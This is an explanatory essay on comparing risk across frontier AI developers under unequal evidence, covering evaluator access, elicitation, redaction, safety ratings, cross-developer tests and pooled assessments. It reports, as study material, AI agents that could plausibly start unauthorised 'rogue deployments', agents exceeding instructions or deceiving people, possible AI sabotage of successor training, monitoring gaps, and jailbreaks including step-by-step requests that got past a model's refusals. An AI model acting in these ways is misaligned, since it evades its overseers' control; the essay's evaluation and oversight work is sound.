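# Comparing risk across AI developers when the evidence about each is unequal

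## What a risk report on several AI developers contains and why its entries may not be comparable

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies, the *developers*, train them. Governments, customers and the public want to know how dangerous each developer's work is. They cannot see inside the companies, so they depend on what each developer writes about itself and on what outsiders find. An *evaluator* is an outside body that tests models, or weighs evidence about them, and then reports on the risk.

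Most evaluators' reports cover one developer or one model, but a few cover several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a think tank's twice-yearly safety ranking placed Anthropic first in July, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). An entry in such a report usually has a kind of harm, a level of risk, some evidence, and an *assessment window*, the period to which the judgement applies. METR's window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its report assessed only whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own, without human knowledge or permission. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months, so its March judgement can't be assumed to hold in December.

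"Risk" has more than one meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a general management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with a safety standard, which defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI. Its narrower definition is useful here too, because it makes risk depend on what a developer's models and practices might do to people, regardless of how much anyone knows about it.

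More reports of this kind are likely soon. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. If each company hires its own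 auditor on its own terms, readers will be comparing half a dozen reports that are each based on different evidence.

### The evaluators and their evidence

METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. Other evaluators are government bodies or specialist firms. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR, whose team now gets what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". Anthropic thinks an evaluator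 needs, among other things, expertise in how evaluations go wrong and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company.

Evaluators do two different jobs. *Fact generation* is producing new evidence, typically by running tests. *Evidence analysis* is judging risk from evidence that somebody else produced. Many published reviews contain only evidence analysis.

Test results are the most familiar product of fact generation. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks and ten business days of access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. METR wanted to know whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. It did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties, which roughly concern whether it pursues the aims its makers intend. A reassuring result on research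 speed would therefore give no reassurance about misalignment, which readers can easily forget when a table reduces each topic to a single cell.

Evidence analysis is usually based on developers' own risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report of August 2026, and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can catch a bad argument, but they are much less likely to catch a fact that the developer left out.

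To find omissions, an evaluator needs internal documents and people to question. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. These sources deserve different weights. A document that staff wrote for their own use, without expecting outsiders to read it, is less likely to have been shaped for an audience than a reply written for the evaluator. Interviews allow follow-up questions, but the evaluator often has to take the answers on trust.

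Incident records are a different kind of evidence because they describe what models did in actual use. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as patterns across the industry. An incident shows that a failure is possible more conclusively than any argument from test scores. But incident counts can be misleading, because a developer that watches its agents closely and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither, even if their agents behave identically.

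### Comparability, and the difference between risk and confidence

Two reported results have *comparability* when a difference between them reflects a difference in risk, and not in how the evaluator obtained the evidence. A little notation helps. Suppose developer A's true risk on some scale is r_A, and the way the evaluator got its evidence pushes the result up or down by b_A. Leaving chance aside, the reported result is y_A = r_A + b_A. For two developers, then,

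y_A − y_B = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B).

Readers want the first bracket and see only the sum. The results are comparable when the second bracket is small beside the first.

Comparability does not require good evidence. If a weak test understates both developers' risk by ten points, the difference between the two estimates is still correct, although both levels are wrong. An excellent assessment of developer A and a mediocre one of developer B can be a poor basis for comparison, although each may be the best available. Improving the evidence about A alone may even make the comparison worse.

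An evaluator's confidence describes how well the evidence supports its judgement of a developer's risk, and it can change while the risk stays the same. METR (2026) distinguished confidence from risk when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One reason was that the argument relied on a survey about model use, which METR considered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. This criticism was of the argument, and the risk could still have been low.

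METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with far deeper access to the company's information, gives a verdict on the risk itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July 2026 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Recording the February review as "high risk" and this one as "low risk" would misrepresent the February review.

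A single grade can be confusing, since a "C" might mean that the assessors found serious problems or that they could not tell whether there were any. It is safer to report the level of risk and the confidence behind it in separate columns, and to leave the level blank where the evidence cannot support one.

### Four differences that break comparability

*Access* means the models, internal information, staff and time that an evaluator may use. It varies widely even among one evaluator's reports. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three, on models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, are labelled "No company involvement". Wide access can make a developer look worse, because the evaluator finds faults that can't be seen from outside. It can also make a developer look better, because the evaluator can confirm safeguards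 that a rival only claims to have.

Access also varies within a single developer's report. METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report using only the text, but for the research-automation section it had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anyone comparing the two reviews to judge which risk is greater would partly be comparing how closely METR could examine each one.

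The *model version* matters because a developer has several models at once: saved copies from partway through training (checkpoints), a candidate for launch, the model on sale, and perhaps a stronger one that only staff use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. By contrast, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drew on evaluations of public models. A developer that shares its newest internal model will tend to look more dangerous than one whose evaluator sees only the model on sale. An early checkpoint can make the finished model seem either safer or more dangerous than it is, because the checkpoint may lack both the abilities and the safety training of the finished model.

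*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It can change a score greatly, even when the model and the danger it poses stay the same. For example, a model that solves a task one time in five, with independent attempts, scores 20% if it gets one attempt, but about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it gets ten and any success counts. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look less capable and its developer look safer. A determined effort to break a developer's safeguards makes that developer look worse than one whose safeguards nobody attacked.

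The remaining difference is in which documents each developer discloses, such as risk reports, safety frameworks and incident logs. A developer that describes its weaknesses candidly gives critics material and can look worse than a competitor that discloses nothing. A developer that discloses selectively can look better than both.

A risk report can omit information because the evaluator never received it (*non-disclosure*) or because the evaluator saw it but may not publish it (*redaction*). Redaction was extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. Redaction on that scale prevents the public from checking the evaluator's judgement, while non-disclosure also weakens the judgement itself.

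These differences tend to occur together. A developer that grants little access usually also decides which model the evaluator can test and how thoroughly, so the distortions may add up in one direction instead of averaging out.

### Developers A, B and C

Three fictional developers make the difficulty concrete. One evaluator has to report on all of them.

| Developer | Model the evaluator can test | Other evidence about safety |
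| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Newest internal model | Internal documents and staff time |
| B | Released model, through an interface | A partly disclosed safety report |
| C | Public product only | No published safety documents |

Suppose the evaluator gives each model the same hundred computer-hacking tasks. A's model solves 62, B's solves 48 and C's solves 31. Based on these scores, C's model appears to be the safest.

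Differences in risk may explain very little of that ranking. A's figure comes from a model that the public cannot yet use, and A's engineers helped the evaluator set it up properly. C's figure comes from a consumer product, which may have filters that block hacking requests, so the evaluator cannot easily tell inability from refusal. C may also have a stronger model in-house. Nobody outside C can say whether that model would have solved 60 tasks under A's conditions, but if it would have, then 29 of the 31 points between A and C come from differences in the evidence.

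C's score of 31 is still useful if the evaluator treats it as a lower bound on what C's model can do. B's 48 and A's 62 are lower bounds too, but A's is probably much closer to its model's real ability. Lower bounds that fall short of real ability by different amounts can't be used to rank the models, and a low one isn't evidence that a model's maximum ability is low.

The same problem arises with safeguards. Suppose A's internal documents show that its monitoring system misses some of the agents working inside the company, and the evaluator reports this gap. B may have the same gap, described on a page it withheld, and C may have no monitoring at all, but the evaluator can't report either. A then appears riskiest because it has the highest capability score and the only documented failure. An evaluator who rewards openness could use the same evidence to rank A best and C worst, but that ranking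 would be no better founded as a statement about risk.

At this stage, the evaluator can judge A's risk with fairly high confidence and B's with much less. For C, the evaluator can only state a minimum level of capability and has no view on safeguards. Readers who insist on ranking the developers by the raw figures will penalise A for what it shared, which gives A a reason to share less next time.

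## How published assessments have compared developers

Evaluators have dealt with unequal evidence in different ways. Some score each developer on what it has published, and others run the same tests on several developers' models. METR once pooled its findings to make the companies hard to compare.

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, drew several distinctions that help to sort these assessments. The one that comes up most is between generating facts and analysing evidence. He suspects that these require very different skills, and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He also distinguishes evaluators who state the facts behind their conclusions from those who rely on private facts and publish only the conclusion. Finally, he separates judging the risk a developer poses now from judging how well it is preparing for later risks.

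Shlegeris's classification also records how easy each assessment makes it to compare companies. He thinks easy comparison helps evaluators who want to press companies to behave better, but is probably a drawback for evaluators who rely on private information to describe the overall level of risk, because it gives developers more to lose by sharing. He classes comparison as easy for document-based ratings and tests of dangerous capabilities, and as "very hard (deliberately)" for METR's 2026 pilot.

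Any table of scores shows which developer came first, even if the scores aren't comparable, so a comparison that is easy to make can still be a bad one.

### Scores based on documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the document-based ratings. In July the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers on 37 indicators of safety practice. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June, including model documentation, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each developer a 35-question survey.

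Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and no rule fixed how much an indicator should count within its domain. One reviewer could therefore give most weight to a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities while another gave it to outside testing. The institute averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

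To make the evidence more even, the institute applied the same search procedure and standards of evidence to every company. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European publication habits. Companies could use the survey to fill gaps in their public records, but only five returned it, and those five have the highest overall scores.

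This could have several causes. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer questions about them. Reviewers may also have learned from the answers about good practices they could not have found elsewhere. Returning the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Readers can't separate these effects using the published scores. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the same edition in which it stopped answering the survey. Its practices may have got worse, or the reviewers may have known less about them.

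The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Its assessment omits some important practices. For example, no indicator covers spending on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose it. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or the average of an A and an F.

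A bigger limitation for comparing risk is that the Index grades practices. Anthropic has the best grade, but the institute's introduction describes Anthropic's Mythos system as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A developer can have better safeguards than its competitors and still pose more risk, because its models can do more damage if the safeguards fail. Similarly, Mistral's F doesn't show that Mistral is the most dangerous of the nine developers.

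The Index takes in every kind of public evidence and leaves reviewers to interpret the differences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

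An earlier SaferAI assessment had used all public documents. Stelling and colleagues gave three reasons for using only the companies' frameworks. First, companies publish very different amounts, so using everything could favour the larger ones. Second, the documentation that accompanies new models varies in depth, even within one company. Third, a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find faults in its models in a 2022 paper, but an outsider can't tell whether the practice continues if the current framework doesn't mention it.

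The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave a company less credit for saying it "may consider" a step than for promising to take it. Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the first round of scoring, and two more checked that similar wording had received similar scores across companies. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any of them, which they can't do with the grades in the Index.

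Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk identification, one of four equally weighted dimensions, scores ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. Almost no company committed to looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

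Using one kind of document makes the scores much more comparable as measures of written commitments, but their connection with risk is weaker. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company with strong internal practices and a vague framework will score too low, and one that doesn't keep its promises will score too high. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual documentation, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward having a process regardless of its quality, so a developer can score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. Developer C from the earlier example, which publishes no safety documents, would not appear in the study.

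The researchers disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because in February 2026 the company replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed.

The table compares the two sets of scores. A dash means the company had not published a framework for the 2025 study to score.

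| Developer | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Returned the institute's survey | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | – |

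Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in one column and a point behind in the other. An older rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that leaves the company discretion. The other two ratings also count factors such as safety research. The researchers see the ratings as complementary because they measure different things, which seems right. A claim that one of these two companies is "safer" therefore depends heavily on which documents the evaluator chose to read.

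AI Lab Watch was a project of Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. According to Shlegeris, it at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. Document-based ratings still have this problem, because staff who know what their company does can easily dismiss a low score that reflects only a lack of disclosure.

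Some of these ratings also share evidence, so they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-framework domain, though the Institute's own reviewers did the scoring, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of research for another domain. The Index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that order than two independent findings would be.

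### Tests of several developers' models

Shlegeris thinks evidence analysis works better than fact generation for comparing companies. Document-based ratings let an evaluator ask the same questions about every company, but the companies write the documents. An evaluator who runs tests can control much more of the process. The most careful examples of such testing come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

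In its first large comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in safeguards was much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

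A difference that large is unlikely to come only from details of the test. But the 8% is a single figure for the American models together, so it can't be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. The evaluation also had a political purpose. A presidential plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST announced the results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". This probably influenced which comparisons CAISI made, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

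CAISI's later reports are more detailed about method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

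p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

CAISI estimated models' abilities and tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of success. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance on some task (odds of 1 to 1), Opus 4.6 should have odds of about 3 to 1, or 75%.

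This method helps with unequal evidence because it can compare models that attempted different tasks. Success on a hard task raises a model's estimated ability more than success on an easy one, wherever the task came from. CAISI also used the method to estimate V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. But the method assumes that a single number describes each model's ability across all the tasks in the calculation.

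To make the results comparable, CAISI gave the models the same budgets of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and the same scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's, which included some that were not public, it resembled a model released eight months earlier. This gap could arise even if everything DeepSeek reported was true, because a developer that chooses its own tests can pick those that show its model at its best. Self-reported scores therefore reflect developers' choices of tests as well as their models' abilities.

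Testing models under different conditions is sometimes fairer than testing them all the same way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is unusually clear about where its conditions differed. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through their online services, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI tested the American models' abilities without their outer safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. For the tests of safeguards, it switched these back on to match what the public gets. GLM-5.2 had no outer safeguards in either set of tests, because someone who downloads it wouldn't have any.

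These conditions were unequal but suited the questions, though they could still be disputed. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The findings therefore describe the downloadable model, and the online service may be safer.

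CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks step by step. CAISI also noted that users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. A less capable model with removable safeguards might pose more or less risk than a stronger model with good ones. CAISI reported ability and safeguards separately and didn't try to settle this, so its reports compare models on several measures but don't rank developers by risk.

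Evaluators can't always run the same tests on every model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026, and they said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks, while its estimates for every other model use more tasks covering more skills. It therefore reports a wider margin of error for Kimi K3.

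That was better than presenting all the estimates as equally solid, but a wider margin allows only for the small number of tasks, not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at the one kind the benchmark covers. A second test gave some reassurance because it pointed the same way. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

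Numbers from different reports may not be comparable, even when the same evaluator wrote them. The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the 41-task benchmark, while CAISI had given it 21.4% two weeks earlier. CAISI also warned that its censorship scores for an older Kimi model were not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek report, because it had since added questions to the test.

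The UK institute has gradually become more willing to name the developers whose models it tests. In its first published results, AISI (2024) tested five models from major companies and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the institute didn't disclose which models they were or whether it had received the latest versions. Readers could compare the anonymised models, but they couldn't use the results to judge any developer.

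The institute also had technical reasons to be cautious about comparison. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how much effort to spend on elicitation for each model as an open question, one that affects how far anyone can compare the results. The institute also thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe. For its first two years the institute shared its findings mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

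AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems but presents mostly combined results. It states that it is not meant to compare particular models or developers, but its results still show large differences between developers. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. For requests about biological weapons, this took an expert ten minutes with one leading system and more than seven hours with another, released six months later. AISI attributed such differences mainly to how much effort companies had put into their safeguards. The report does not name the companies behind the two systems.

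In the same report, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models in a public attack competition. Greater capability is therefore very weak evidence that one developer's model has stronger safeguards than another's.

By 2026, AISI was comparing named models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with the same token limit. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model released almost seven months before it, but AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it hadn't tried any special methods to improve their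 performance.

CAISI, using different tasks, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. Because the two evaluators used different tests, their shared result is less likely to be an accident of either test. The two evaluations could still share a bias, for example if standard scaffolding suits American models better than Chinese ones.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared two Claude models with four of its own. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at obeying a system's built-in rules when a user tried to override them, but generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

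OpenAI warned that the exercise did not aim at "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. This imbalance can distort results. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude prompts that people had written while looking for weaknesses in particular models, mainly OpenAI's. Claude did very well, but nobody had put the same effort into finding Claude's own weaknesses, so its lead could be partly or wholly due to that difference. On one of the jailbreak tests, mistakes by the automatic grader instead counted against Claude, which drew level with o3 once OpenAI had corrected for them.

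According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, but o4-mini was among the OpenAI models more willing to cooperate with misuse. In OpenAI's tests, o4-mini had been one of the better models at resisting jailbreaks. The two companies were measuring different things, so a reader who saw only one report would have formed an opinion of o4-mini that depended on which report it was.

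The exchange was useful for finding faults, which was its main purpose. It is a weak comparison of developers, and both companies had a commercial interest in the result.

### One conclusion about four developers

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI avoided comparing the companies. In its *Progress Report* (late 2025), METR had said it planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public judgement about the industry. Shlegeris classes the pilot as both fact generation and evidence analysis, and notes that its conclusions depended slightly on private facts because METR didn't attribute some of its information to particular companies.

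METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, which removed one common source of unequal evidence. It tested the models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. It also asked the companies how they used AI agents internally, and collected incidents in which agents had gone beyond their instructions or deceived people. These incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

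METR drew a single set of conclusions from all this. AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR said its broad analysis and deep access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

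With pooled results, outsiders can't tell which of the four companies has the most work to do, and a company with poor practices gets the same public verdict as one with good practices. METR accepted this drawback. By Shlegeris's reasoning, pooling also has a benefit, because companies risk less by sharing information that nobody can use to rank them.

The worrying half of METR's conclusion, that agents at these companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, might be true of all four companies or only some. The reassuring half is true only if it holds for every company, so it sets an upper limit on this danger at each one and requires good evidence about all four.

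Suppose an evaluator is assessing developers A, B and C as a group. It has full access to A and finds that A's agents could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't hide a large one. The evaluator could report that at least one of the three developers has agents that could start a small rogue deployment, even if it knew little about B or C. But it couldn't say that none of the developers' agents could hide a large one, because it has seen only C's public product and doesn't know what C's agents could hide.

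## Choosing the question and deciding whether to name developers

METR could leave its four companies unranked because its question didn't require a ranking. An evaluator should choose its question before collecting evidence, since the question determines which models it has to see and what it can promise developers in return for access. The evaluator has to decide what to judge, whether to judge it as it is now or as it may become, and whether to report a level of risk, a ranking or a total.

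### A model, a deployed system or a whole developer

A *deployed system* is a model plus everything around it when people use it, such as filters, tools and monitoring. A whole developer includes all its models and systems, its computers, and the people who decide what to build and release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against *abstraction errors*, which people make when they judge a whole company from only one part of it. An audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the company. The paper describes four ways this can happen, and developer B can illustrate them.

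Suppose the evaluator tests B's released model and finds that it reliably refuses to help with hacking. B also has an internal research model with fewer restrictions and wider permissions, which the evaluator never sees. The finding is true, but a reader who concludes from it that B is safe has made the error the paper calls *portfolio blindness*.

A month later, B gives the released model a new tool and loosens one of its filters. The model is the same, but because of this *configuration drift*, the test result describes a system that no longer exists.

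A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe, which the paper calls *non-compositional safety*. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when software has it carry out a long series of actions. CAISI's step-by-step requests got past GLM-5.2's refusals in a similar way. The same error can also overstate risk, because strong controls may keep risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

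Finally, B may protect its public interface well but its stored model weights badly. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues call this *boundary mismatch*, and note that thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier developers.

Most of these errors make a developer look safer than it is, especially if the developer chooses what the evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the whole company as the main unit and examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters partly because computing power that a company can't account for may be a sign of a large, undisclosed training run.

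The case for judging whole developers is strongest for risks from misaligned AI, because these can arise before a model is released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) predicts that sabotage by AI systems will matter first inside AI companies, where the systems could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. METR concluded from its pilot that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

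A narrower unit is better when the decision is narrower. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know about the deployed system it would use, and someone worried about a downloadable model needs to know about the model without its outer safeguards. The available evidence may also limit the choice of unit. The evaluator can assess A as a company but has seen only C's public product, so it can either compare all three developers' public products or compare A and B more fully and leave C out. It shouldn't compare a verdict on A as a company with a verdict on C's chatbot.

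### Current risk or preparedness

Shlegeris argues that judging current risk and judging preparedness both have drawbacks. Current risks are likely to be minor until shortly before they become severe, so a run of reassuring reports may give little warning. Judging preparedness requires many assumptions about how AI will develop and what could go wrong, and critics can dispute them.

The answers can also rank developers in opposite orders. If C's best model is weak and C has no plans for a stronger one, C may pose little risk now but be the least prepared of the three. A may pose more risk now but be much better prepared. A single grade combining current risk and preparedness would hide what a regulator most needs to know about each developer.

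Developers' documents increasingly keep the questions apart. Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports on the safety of its models at the time of publication, and a separate Roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for something in between. Signatories must explain why a model's risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. Evaluators could usefully adopt this requirement so that readers can tell when a judgement about current risk is out of date.

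### A level, a ranking or an industry total

A developer's absolute level of risk can be estimated without comparing it to other developers. Ranking developers requires comparable evidence about all of them. Calculating an industry total requires an estimate for each developer, but the total is the same regardless of which estimate belongs to which developer.

Suppose that three developers have a 1%, 2% and 5% chance of a particular bad outcome over the next year, and that the outcomes are independent, so an outcome at one developer doesn't change the chances at the others. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, so the chance of at least one bad outcome is about 7.8%. Swapping the developers' names would not change this figure, so an evaluator can publish it without revealing which developer is riskiest.

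Independence is doubtful, because developers use similar training methods, buy similar software and hire from the same pool. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in a monitoring tool they all use causes the bad outcome at all three. The effect depends on whether the original estimates already included the risk from this flaw.

If they did, the individual risks are still 1%, 2% and 5%, but they overlap. The chance of at least one bad outcome is then

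1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95) / 0.995² ≈ 6.9%.

This is lower than before, but the chance of all three failing together rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200. If the estimates left out the flaw, the total rises to 1 − (0.922 × 0.995), or about 8.3%. With the individual risks fixed, the total must lie between 5%, when the less likely failures happen only alongside the most likely one, and 8%, when no two happen together. The chance of several failures at once may matter more to policymakers than where the total falls in that range.

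A total does not remove the problem of unequal evidence. If the 5% risk is C's, and the evidence about C is so thin that its risk could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, the total under independence could be from 4% to 17.5%. C, which disclosed the least, contributes nearly all the uncertainty. A total also doesn't show where to act. Cutting the 5% risk to 2% would bring the total down to 4.9%, but that requires knowing which developer the risk comes from.

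The table matches some decisions to the kind of judgement they need.

| Decision | What to judge | Form of answer | Who needs the names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a government should prepare for a serious failure this year | All developers | Industry total | Nobody |
| Whether a hospital should use a product | Deployed system | Level | The hospital |
| Which developer an inspector should visit first | Whole developers | Ranking | The inspector |
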